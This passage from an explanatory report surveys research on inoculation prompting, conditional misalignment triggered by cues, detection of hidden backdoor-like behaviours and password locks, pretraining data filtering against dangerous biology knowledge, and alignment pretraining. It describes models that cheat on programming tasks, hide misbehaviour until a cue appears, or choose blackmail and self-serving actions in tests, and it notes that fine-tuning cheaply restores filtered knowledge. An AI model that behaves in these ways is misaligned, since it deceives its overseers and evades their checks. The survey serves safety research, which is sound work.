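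They ran the main test in three settings: French with capitals, French with extreme sports, and advertising with extreme sports. After inoculation prompting, all four kinds of prompt could bring out the unwanted trait. They found no new triggers in any setting after training with the plain adapter. The gated adapter left a few weak triggers in one setting, and complementary gates left clear ones in two, though these were much weaker than the triggers left by prompting. The gates that preserve more of the wanted trait therefore leave more triggers than the plain adapter does.

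These counts do not show how often triggers arise in general, because the researchers chose settings in which inoculation prompting was known to create them. In the poetic-style setting, they found no clear new trigger after prompting.

The difference between the methods makes sense, because a user can easily type something that resembles the training instruction but can't reattach an adapter that the developer has deleted. Riché and colleagues also looked for triggers they had not thought of. They had an automated auditor hold 20 conversations with each of several models from the two sports settings, then tried the most harmful prompts it found on every model. These prompts did not make the models trained with plain or gated adapters significantly more harmful than the original models. The researchers consider this only weak evidence that no hidden triggers remain.

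A user who openly asks for the unwanted trait can still get it from a model trained with any of these adapters, often more easily than from a model trained on clean data. Riché and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning with any method makes a model somewhat less likely to refuse.

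## Behaviour that is confined to a context and behaviour that is absent

The automated auditor found no clear sign of hidden triggers in models trained with inoculation adapters, and Riché and colleagues were right to call this weak evidence. Suppose the company fine-tunes one version of the biology tutor on transcripts that contain no flattery, and another on the flattering teacher's transcripts, with some method to suppress the flattery. Both tutors answer 1,000 test questions without flattering anyone. But every transcript opened with a line such as "Lesson 12, Year 10", and the second tutor still flatters any student whose message opens that way. The test doesn't reveal this because none of its questions opens with such a line.

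The first tutor lacks the trait, while the second has it but shows it only in one context. If 1,000 answers contain no flattery, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3% for questions of that kind, but it learns nothing about other kinds. Suppose one real message in 10,000 opens with the cue, a lesson number. A random sample of 1,000 messages has only about a 10% chance of including such a message, but a tutor that receives a million messages a day will receive about 100 of them.

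Here, a trait is "absent" from a model if, under prompts that don't ask for it, the model shows it no more often than a similar model that was never trained on it. Prompts that ask for the trait are excluded because almost any model will, for example, flatter when told to. Both models must get the same prompts, because some prompts bring out bad behaviour in any model.

To look for a difference between the tutors, the company could test both on inputs that resemble the training data, retrain both briefly to see whether the behaviour returns faster in one, or compare their internal activations.

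### Testing with prompts that resemble the training data

Dubiński and colleagues tested three remedies for emergent misalignment: diluting the bad data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three did well on the usual questions, but some misalignment came back when the prompts shared features with the training data. They call this conditional misalignment.

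In their first experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which the fish dishes contained something poisonous, such as oleander leaves, and all the other dishes were safe. They then asked eight open-ended questions, each in an ordinary version and in one that mentioned fish or the sea. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. It gave misaligned answers 1.4% of the time when a user asked which historical figures to invite to a seafood dinner, 4.3% when a user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% when a user was bored on a fishing trip. None of these users wanted a recipe, so the bad behaviour had spread to new subjects, but only in questions that mentioned fish or the sea. It was less confined in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when only 10% of the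 recipes were poisonous.

The effect was much larger with insecure code. The researchers mixed it with ordinary helpful conversations, and GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the usual test, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. They then added a system prompt telling the model to write every answer as a Python text string. With only 20% insecure code, GPT-4o's rate under this prompt was 22.3% and GPT-4.1's was 31.2%. At 90%, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. Diluting the insecure code therefore protected GPT-4o far less under this prompt than in the usual test.

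Training on good data afterwards worked better. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time under the coding prompt, though this was still about ten times the rate without the prompt. However, when Anthropic researchers gave chat-based safety training to models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents.

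A single cue shows that the trait is present if it brings out the trait in the suspect model but not in a comparison model. Failing to find such a cue is much weaker evidence that the trait is absent, especially if the tester doesn't know the training data. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that such a tester would guess the right cues or that it is practical to try every possible one.

### Where the cue comes from

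*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) explains conditional misalignment as a spurious correlation, in which the model relies on a feature that happens to accompany the bad answers. If a dataset mixes bad medical advice with good answers on other subjects, every prompt that mentions a medical situation has a bad answer. The model can then use the situation as a cue to misbehave, whatever the user asks for. In the mixture of policies, one that misbehaves only in medical contexts fits all the data, while one that misbehaves everywhere fits the good examples badly.

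Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, found the same pattern without the good examples that this explanation seems to require for contrast. Saxena fine-tuned three open models only on harmful medical advice, and every training prompt included an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. On unrelated questions, the models gave misaligned answers 12.2–22.8% of the time with the instruction and at most 1.0% of the time without it. The contrast may have come from earlier training, in which the models saw many good answers without such tags.

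The cue worked through its meaning as well as its exact wording. Rephrasing the tag instruction in two different ways roughly halved the rate in one model, from 21.8% to 11.2% and 10.0%. Another model learned to misbehave when told to start its answer with "it looks like a duck", and did so more often with "it quacks like a duck" (23.8% against 17.5%). The misbehaviour was also less confined to the cue for some subjects. After training on risky financial advice, the models gave misaligned answers 6–16% of the time without the cue. Saxena suggests that ideas such as risk and return turn up in so much ordinary knowledge that the model can't easily separate them from it.

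### Inoculation prompts can become cues

An inoculation prompt appears in every training example, so the model could easily learn it as a cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained model gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", but the original model and one trained on secure code did not.

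Their most extreme result comes from a dataset in which 90 answers match facts about Hitler, such as a favourite composer, and each of those questions specifies the same unusual answer format. The other 3,000 examples are ordinary. Without inoculation, models trained on this data said their name was Hitler 31% of the time when asked in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave that name at most 1% of the time once the prompt was removed, but the rate was close to 100% when it was restored. Models trained without inoculation never gave the name under this prompt, so the prompt alone doesn't produce the effect.

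The inoculated models also sometimes claimed to be Hitler when given the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which has the opposite meaning, or "When roleplaying, be funny!". The second example is weak evidence against inoculation, since the same prompt raised the rate to 69% in models that had never been inoculated. When a different inoculation prompt was used, about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might, only close paraphrases of it triggered the trait. The choice of inoculation prompt can therefore affect how easily a user might trigger the trait by accident.

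Riché and Warncke offer a general account of these results. They call a trait conditionalised to a pattern if it is much stronger under prompts with the pattern than under varied prompts without it. In their view, inoculation works by quickly tying the unwanted trait to the training prompt, which reduces the pressure on the model to learn a general version. But if the prompt is fixed, the wanted trait can become tied to it too.

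To separate the two effects, they repeated seven earlier experiments with irrelevant training prompts, such as a statement that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise. In several, an irrelevant prompt suppressed some trait, occasionally as effectively as a real inoculation prompt did. Testing under a different neutral system prompt from the one used in training could also make emergent misalignment look weaker. But irrelevant prompts did not suppress anything in the experiment with Spanish and capital letters. Each result also comes from a single training run. They still think that when inoculation works well, most of the effect is specific to the unwanted trait.

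They also tried replacing the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of paraphrases, so that the model had no exact wording to rely on. This usually restored much of the wanted trait, but often brought back the unwanted one. They recommend that researchers train a comparison model with an irrelevant prompt, and use different system prompts for the baseline, the treated model and the test.

#### Training on the model's own answers

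Companies that use inoculation in reinforcement learning train a model on answers it wrote itself, often with its reasoning included. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether either feature prevents conditional misalignment, using trivia questions with deliberately wrong answers. After training on wrong answers it had written under the inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when it saw that prompt again, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Training on its own answers also eliminated misalignment under similar and opposite prompts. Using self-written answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

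Including reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment. After training on another model's answers alone, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 18.4% of the time, compared with 3.1% when the data included that model's reasoning. The researchers suggest that the reasoning gives an innocent explanation for the wrong answer, for example that the user asked for one. But when they generated answers with reasoning and deleted the reasoning before training, the rate was still only 6.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the reasoning text, perhaps the empty reasoning markers that remained or a difference in the answers themselves.

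Dubiński and colleagues suggest that these remedies may still be worth using, because they often eliminate misalignment in ordinary use and usually make it rarer even when a cue is present, as long as developers know that a clean score on standard tests doesn't prove a model is aligned. This seems right, though the remedy didn't make the behaviour rarer under a cue in the Hitler experiment, where the inoculation prompt brought out the name far more often than it had appeared without inoculation. The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, which only roughly approximates how companies train their products, and did not test full reinforcement learning.

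### Retraining the model and looking inside it

Brief retraining can provide evidence of a hidden trait even if nobody knows its cue. The company could fine-tune both tutors on a few flattering replies at a time and see which one starts flattering everyone sooner. If the second tutor relapses much sooner, the trait was probably still in its weights. The comparison needs a model that never learned to flatter, because flattery is easy to learn and might appear quickly in both tutors. Even if the difference were clear, the company would not know which messages already bring the trait out.

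Measuring a model's activations can help to find such messages. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated two Qwen2.5 models against several kinds of harmful advice. On average, the smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time under the inoculation prompt. The researchers averaged each model's activations at the end of the inoculated training prompts, then measured how close other system prompts brought the model to that average. Prompts that brought it closer tended to produce more misalignment, with rank correlations of 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger. Similarity between the prompts' texts predicted misalignment less well (0.67 and 0.51).

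The same method would let the tutor's makers rank thousands of candidate messages without generating any answers, then test the most suspicious ones. But it requires the original training prompts, which someone who downloads the finished model won't have. The correlations also don't prove that the similar activations cause the misbehaviour.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for hidden behaviour without needing the training data or the cue. They train a second model, which they assume to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The second model learns how the suspect normally works but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour. Prompts on which the two models' activations still differ a lot may therefore be close to a trigger.

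In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. The mismatch on such prompts was 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless ones, and even prompts that came close without setting off the behaviour were 3.7 above it. The signal was much weaker for a political slant that appeared only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position (7.0 against 3.7). The method can only flag prompts that the auditor thinks to include. The researchers added by hand a few groups of prompts near the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain some. A large mismatch also shows only that the model is doing something unusual, which may be harmless.

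### When a developer wants confinement

In many products, the developer wants a behaviour to stay in its context. A games company may want a villain to lie to the player without its customer service assistant learning to lie as well. OpenAI wanted this kind of boundary around ChatGPT's Nerdy personality, but the personality's habit of mentioning goblins spread beyond it. The company retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which never had it, mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI then instructed its coding tool Codex to avoid mentioning them, which hides the habit without removing it from the model, and published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

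Good behaviour may also need to be confined to a context. Selecting by sex is normal for a farmer choosing animals but wrong for an employer choosing staff. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on about 1,000 appropriate answers about subjects such as animal breeding. On questions about equality between people, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Similarly, models trained to recommend keeping and sharing research data gave the same advice about app users' personal data. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the training data did not reliably fix the privacy problem, but adding good examples from the affected subject did.

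Reliably confining a behaviour therefore seems to require training examples on both sides of the boundary. Mai and Kaczér provide the clearest test. They trained a Qwen model on bad advice about security, law or medicine, and added general safety examples equal to 20% of the dataset. Then they replaced half of the safety examples with copies of the other half, adding a sentence or two from one of the training prompts to each copy. The copies kept their good answers, so the training data also paired the context of the bad advice with good behaviour. The table gives the rate of misaligned answers to broad questions when each question came after a sentence about the user's situation, such as a medical situation for the model trained on medicine.

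| Safety examples added | Security | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| General examples only | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half copies, with nothing attached | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Half copies, with sentences from everyday chats | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half copies, with sentences from the training prompts | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

The model still gave bad advice 93–99% of the time when asked about its training subject, so the extra examples changed where the behaviour appeared without removing it from that subject. Confinement isn't enough when the behaviour is bad medical advice, but the same approach could keep a villain's lies inside a game. Sentences from everyday chats achieved most of the improvement, which is encouraging for developers who don't know what cue their data contain. However, the experiment used one small model, and the test sentences came from the same subjects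 as the attached ones.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues define successful confinement more strictly: the trait should appear when a prompt directly asks for it, but not when a prompt merely resembles such a request. They paired their clean training examples with neutral prompts, unrelated facts, instructions with the opposite meaning, and orders to ignore the inoculation prompt. The trait leaked less with this variety than with a single neutral prompt, including under kinds of prompts absent from the training data.

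They also made the trait depend on a password. Examples with the unwanted trait contained the inoculation prompt and the rare string "dziew", while clean examples had a wrong password or none. The correct password then brought out the trait far more than any near miss they tried. A reserved token, a vocabulary entry that never appears in ordinary text, worked about as well. An operator can strip this token from users' messages so that only its own software can switch the behaviour on.

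The lock isn't perfect, because in some settings the password brought out part of the trait even without the inoculation prompt. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tested it only after supervised fine-tuning, and later training could shift the boundary, as it may have done with the goblins. A company that relies on confinement would need to retest the model after every round of training, using both ordinary prompts and prompts just outside the boundary. The lock also works only while the company runs the model itself, since anyone with the weights can insert the token or train the model to show the trait without it.

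## Keeping a capability from being learned by filtering the training data

If a model never learned a behaviour, even someone who has its weights cannot unlock it. The most direct way to get such a model is to remove the relevant material from the data before pretraining. The biology tutor's makers would cut the passages on diagnosis and treatment from their textbooks and journals, then train a model from scratch on what is left.

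Developers already do some filtering but publish few details. OpenAI filtered an open-weight model's pretraining data for harmful content, particularly on biosecurity, according to company documentation quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal information from a new model's pretraining data and leaves detection of individual harms for later. Most public evidence on how well filtering works therefore comes from research models much smaller than commercial ones.

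### From a definition to a filtered dataset

The developer first defines the forget domain, which is difficult for the tutor because biology and medicine overlap. They then collect examples from inside and outside the domain and train a classifier on them, typically a small model that gives each document a score. Finally, they choose a threshold, remove every document that scores above it, and train the generative model on the rest.

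The classifier has to be cheap to run, because a pretraining dataset can contain hundreds of millions of documents. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to detect text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best on a labelled test, but running it over the whole dataset would have cost too much. The researchers instead tried a much smaller fine-tuned model, both alone and in a two-step filter with Sonnet. Filtering with the small model alone reduced the trained model's harmful knowledge, but the two-step filter did not reduce it at all. Chen and colleagues suspect that the labelled test was misleading because language models had written its documents, which differ from real ones.

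With the small classifier, accuracy on questions related to such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

Scores on harmless subjects, including ordinary chemistry and biology, did not drop significantly at the chosen threshold. But the test could not show a large effect, because even the unfiltered model did not score far above chance.

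### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe a filter's mistakes:

precision = flagged documents that belong to the forget domain / all flagged documents

recall = flagged documents that belong to the forget domain / all documents that belong to it

A filter with low precision throws away useful text, and one with low recall lets unwanted text through. Lowering the threshold usually improves recall but reduces precision.

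O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, chose very high recall for a filter meant to remove knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon. As a relatively harmless stand-in for that knowledge, they used the subjects of 24,453 papers that experts had collected for a benchmark called WMDP. A language model extracted 6,178 technical terms, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly", from these papers. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of them.

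On a test set of 30,330 documents, the list had a recall of 98.21% and a precision of 44.02%. Those percentages imply roughly these counts:

| | In the forget domain | Outside it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,616 | 13,500 | 24,116 |
| Kept | 193 | 6,021 | 6,214 |
| Total | 10,809 | 19,521 | 30,330 |

The filter misses hardly anything but also flags more than two-thirds of the harmless documents. The test exaggerates this problem in one way, because many of its harmless documents were biology papers or web pages that contained terms from the list. In the actual pretraining data, the list flagged only 8.42% of about 410 million documents.

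Precision on the actual data could still be much lower than 44%, because it also depends on how common the unwanted documents are. Suppose 1% of the dataset, or 4.1 million documents, belongs to the forget domain. With the same 98% recall, the filter catches about 4.03 million of them and misses about 73,000. It removes about 34.5 million documents in total, so its precision is about 12%.

To keep more of the harmless text, O'Brien and colleagues added a second stage, in which a trained classifier reviews the documents that the list has flagged. They set its threshold for removal very low, at 0.0105 out of 1. In the higher-quality text used at the end of pretraining, this reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. A threshold of 0.5 reduced it to 2.02%. The whole procedure added at most 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

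### What a filtered model knows

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, replacing the removed documents so that every model trained on the same amount of text. They tested the models on dangerous biology in two ways. The first was a multiple-choice test with four answers per question. For the second, they measured the probability the model gave each answer without showing it the other options, then compared the probabilities. The table gives accuracy, and guessing gives 25% on both biology tests.

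| Filter | Biology, options shown | Biology, options not shown | MMLU (57 subjects) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Word list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with classifier added for the final data | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

When the answer options are hidden, the filtered models do no better than guessing. They score higher when the options are shown, which may partly reflect skill at multiple-choice tests. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original benchmark. The researchers had already removed 405 questions that three other models answered correctly without seeing the question, but some clues probably remained. The filtered models do not score consistently lower on general tests, though filtering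 with the word list alone lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points.

They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens from papers of the kind they had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected only after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge.

This resistance is cheap to overcome, though. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the greater obstacle, since the benchmark and its collection of papers cost over $200,000 to make. The need for data would hold back only attackers who cannot find a suitable collection online.

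A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that are hard for non-experts but easy for anyone with the abstract of the relevant paper. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to use information in the prompt. A student who pastes a page from a medical textbook into the tutor's prompt could probably get answers based on that page.

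A filtered model can still use sensitive information supplied in its prompt. This matters less if the user could have read the material unaided, and it may even be useful to a company that runs its own model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a model connected to a database of sensitive knowledge, and everyone else the same model without the database. A safeguard applied after pretraining stopped models from using supplied abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and an abstract in the prompt. The researchers also tried adding false documents about the removed subject to the training data, but this gave no clear benefit and often raised scores on the dangerous questions.

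### Removing tokens instead of documents

Filtering whole documents is crude when a page contains only a sentence or two of unwanted material. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine from a model while keeping biology, which is almost exactly the tutor's problem. Their classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of the documents in an educational web dataset. A document filter removed 18% of the documents, but about half the tokens in those documents were not medical.

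A model can learn even from short fragments of text. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned basic French from occasional French phrases in them. A filter that removes whole documents can catch such fragments only by also discarding a lot of other text.

Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. Consider the sentence "Foxglove grows in woodland and is the source of digoxin, which treats heart failure." A token filter could keep the words about woodland and act only on the medical words at the end. They did this in two ways. With loss masking, the model reads the medical words as context, but the software ignores the loss on them, so the model gets no direct training in predicting them. Token removal also replaces each medical word with a placeholder, which hides the medical content completely but makes the surrounding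 text less coherent.

Labelling tokens takes care, because a word like "virus" may refer to an infection or a computer program. The researchers first used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can often describe in words. They identified 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two. They extended each label to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical feature, so that the filter would catch all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter". Labelling the whole dataset this way would have taken too much compute, so they used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a small classifier that reads the text in both directions.

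#### How much medicine was left

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data. They compared the models by how much computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. Matching the largest model trained with token removal took about 1/7,000 of the computation that had gone into the filtered model, which they call a 7,000-fold slowdown. With document filtering, it took about 1/30, a 30-fold slowdown.

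These figures measure differences in computation, which are much larger than the corresponding differences in loss because loss falls slowly as computation grows. If loss were proportional to computation to the power −0.1, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 2.4 times as high, and a 30-fold slowdown a loss about 1.4 times as high.

Tests of medical knowledge confirm the loss. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, the filtered models scored close to chance. Another model judged free-form answers to common health questions, and rated those from the token-filtered models correct at most about a tenth as often as those from the unfiltered model. When asked how adults get botulism, a model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, filtered models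 compared temperatures in degrees Celsius.

Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores, but scores in non-scientific subjects and in sciences other than biology and medicine showed no noticeable loss. In a separate comparison using models with 521 million parameters, the researchers varied the share of tokens removed from 3% to 50%. Token filtering consistently harmed biology performance less than document filtering did when both reduced medical knowledge by the same amount.

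The tutor's makers could not simply copy this filter, however. Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine on the subjects in medical exams, so it includes human physiology, immunology and virology but leaves out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy. A tutor trained on their data might answer questions about kidneys poorly and still give advice on depression. A better classifier would not fix this, because it would only apply the same definition more accurately.

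#### Scale, errors and timing

The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, because the unfiltered ones improved faster at medicine. Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in protein language models, which predict missing parts of a protein's sequence. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. When the models were tested on predicting the effects of mutations, increasing their size improved filtered models only 36% as much as unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

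The average hides large differences between viruses. At 3 billion parameters, most of the drop in performance on this test came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Performance on the family that includes influenza hardly changed, so the filter would offer little protection to someone worried about influenza. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 or less in computing costs. The sequences come from a public database, so a lack of data would not prevent this.

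Mislabelled tokens make filtering less effective. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors left the model with noticeably more medical ability. A developer can compensate by lowering the threshold so that the filter removes more text. This makes the model somewhat worse at everything, but a large model can still learn most useful subjects from the text that remains. Gradient routing is designed to tolerate labelling errors better. Filtering only the last 60% of the training data was about a tenth as effective as filtering all of it, so a developer can't leave the decision until near the end of pretraining. Rathi and Radford expect that a developer could add the medical text back later at reasonable cost, so a company that wants versions with and without medicine need not pretrain both from scratch.

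### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

The tutor should politely decline medical questions, not answer them wrongly by, for example, blaming botulism on social media. A model might need to know some medicine to recognise what it should refuse, and earlier research on toxic text supports this. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that models trained on the most heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxic text. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that toxic pretraining data gives a model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity. Such a model is more toxic at first, but later training can suppress the toxicity more easily.

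Rathi and Radford got the opposite result with medicine. They fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and didn't refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering did badly, because it refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

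The proposed explanation for the difference is that a token-filtered model can refuse medical questions just by noticing words it was never trained on, but can't detect toxic text this way because it consists mostly of ordinary words in hurtful combinations. In another test, token-filtered models distinguished medical text from other text nearly as well as the unfiltered model, but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. They could therefore learn to refuse medicine as a whole, but probably not to explain first aid while refusing to recommend doses.

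O'Brien and colleagues propose a related distinction between knowledge and propensities. Precise facts about a virus appear in few documents, and a model that hasn't read those documents usually can't guess the facts. Propensities such as insulting people or helping with harmful requests don't depend on precise facts, so a model can pick them up from many sources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

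### Facts that a model can infer

Even a filter with perfect recall removes only documents that contain the unwanted information, and a model may be able to work out that information from the harmless documents that remain. Suppose the tutor's training data never give the dose of a drug, but include thousands of pharmacy records that list each patient's weight and how many tablets they took home. Together, the records determine how the dose depends on weight, even though no single record reveals it.

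Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this kind of inference by giving real cities meaningless names. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance or direction between "City 50337" and known cities, for example that it is 16,900 km from Sydney. One distance places the city on a circle around Sydney, and the circles around several known cities cross at a single point. Here the point was Paris, which none of the training examples named. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away and added noise to the distances, so that the model could not rely on a close neighbour or a memorised figure.

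They trained ten models on about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities. The models could then often say which country a hidden city was in or what people ate there, with none of the distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers checked how often the models gave the same answer about the other hidden cities. The models were consistently more likely to give an answer when asked about the city it was correct for.

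Similar experiments worked with other hidden facts. Models trained on individual coin flips could report that a coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could write down the function that connected them. Putting up to 200 of the examples in the prompt worked less well than fine-tuning. This suggests that the models reached their conclusions during training, rather than working them out from remembered examples when asked.

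Later studies found other forms of the same ability. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that could report habits that their training data never named. For example, models fine-tuned on consistently risky choices described themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes models that use facts from earlier training to explain examples they see later. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites work in which training on 19th-century bird names led a model to behave as if it lived in the 19th century.

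It is hard to say how much this weakens real filters. Treutlein and colleagues gave their models thousands of consistent clues about one simple fact, and the models still inferred it unreliably, especially when the hidden structure was complex. Clues about how to make a pathogen more dangerous would be sparser and harder to combine. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they gave to both, and current models are far more capable than either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter.

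According to the same review, filtering probably can't separate skills as closely connected as attacking and defending computer systems. Rathi and Radford also acknowledge that their classifier detects medical content rather than whatever text improves medical ability. A chapter on statistics might help a model interpret a clinical trial, but a medical filter wouldn't remove it.

### Filtering what a model reads about AI

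Filtering can also target propensities. Anthropic's researchers suspected that models learn bad behaviour from pretraining text such as science fiction about treacherous machines. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models on datasets that differed in their text about AI.

One model trained on ordinary web text. For a second model, the researchers removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-human characters negatively, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in difficult situations.

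Each test question described a situation and offered an AI assistant two actions, one of them misaligned, such as making its successor loyal to its own goals. The researchers based the synthetic documents on questions drawn from articles about AI safety. They held back a second set, drawn from textbooks, to see whether the effect carried over. The table gives the rate of misaligned choices before any further training.

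| Pretraining data | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more, even with the negative text left in. Doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had read nothing about how an AI should act when the stakes are high. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a bad option and rejects it. Similarly, Anthropic found that stories about well-behaved AI characters reduced blackmail in its tests.

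The filter removed most discussion of AI, good and bad, so the experiment does not show that negative stories alone caused the difference between the filtered and unfiltered models. The documents about badly behaved AI test this more directly, and they had only a small effect on one set of questions and none on the other.

Some of the benefit remained after later training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same training as chat assistants. Under a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model whose data included examples of well-behaved AI then chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model whose data included examples of badly behaved AI was also less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to train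 away, as with toxic text.

Good examples can be added late in pretraining, whereas a filter against medical knowledge works much better when applied from the start. Adding good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining reduced misaligned choices after chat training to 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. The models with good examples scored 2–4 percentage points lower on average across seven general tests, and the filtered model scored about 1 point lower. Each version was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

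The tests used simple choices between two options, so they don't show how a more capable model would act when it has tools and a long task to finish. Good examples in pretraining also failed to prevent emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering out information that a misbehaving model could exploit, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor its reasoning. The developer is then again trying to withhold knowledge, and filtering does that better than it changes a model's character.

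## Storing a capability in parts that can be removed

A model trained on filtered data can still learn from any text the filter missed. Each training run also produces only one model, so a company that wants to sell a tutor without medical knowledge to schools and one with it to medical colleges would have to train two.

The company could instead train on all the data and control where the network stores medical knowledge. It would set aside a small group of weights and let medical passages change only those weights. It would then delete them from the copies it sells to schools and give the colleges the whole network.

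### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a general way to store a capability in removable parts of a model. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing adds masks that depend on the example, so the developer decides which weights each example can change.

To compute gradients, the software works backwards through the network from the loss. At each step v of the computation, it adds up the contributions from the later steps u that use v's output. Gradient routing multiplies each contribution by a mask α:

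routed gradient at v = sum over u of α(v, u) × (routed gradient at u) × ∂u/∂v

The last factor measures how strongly v affects u. A mask of 1 lets the gradient through and a mask of 0 blocks it, so training is ordinary if every mask is 1. The masks apply only in the backward pass, so the whole network still takes part in predicting the text.

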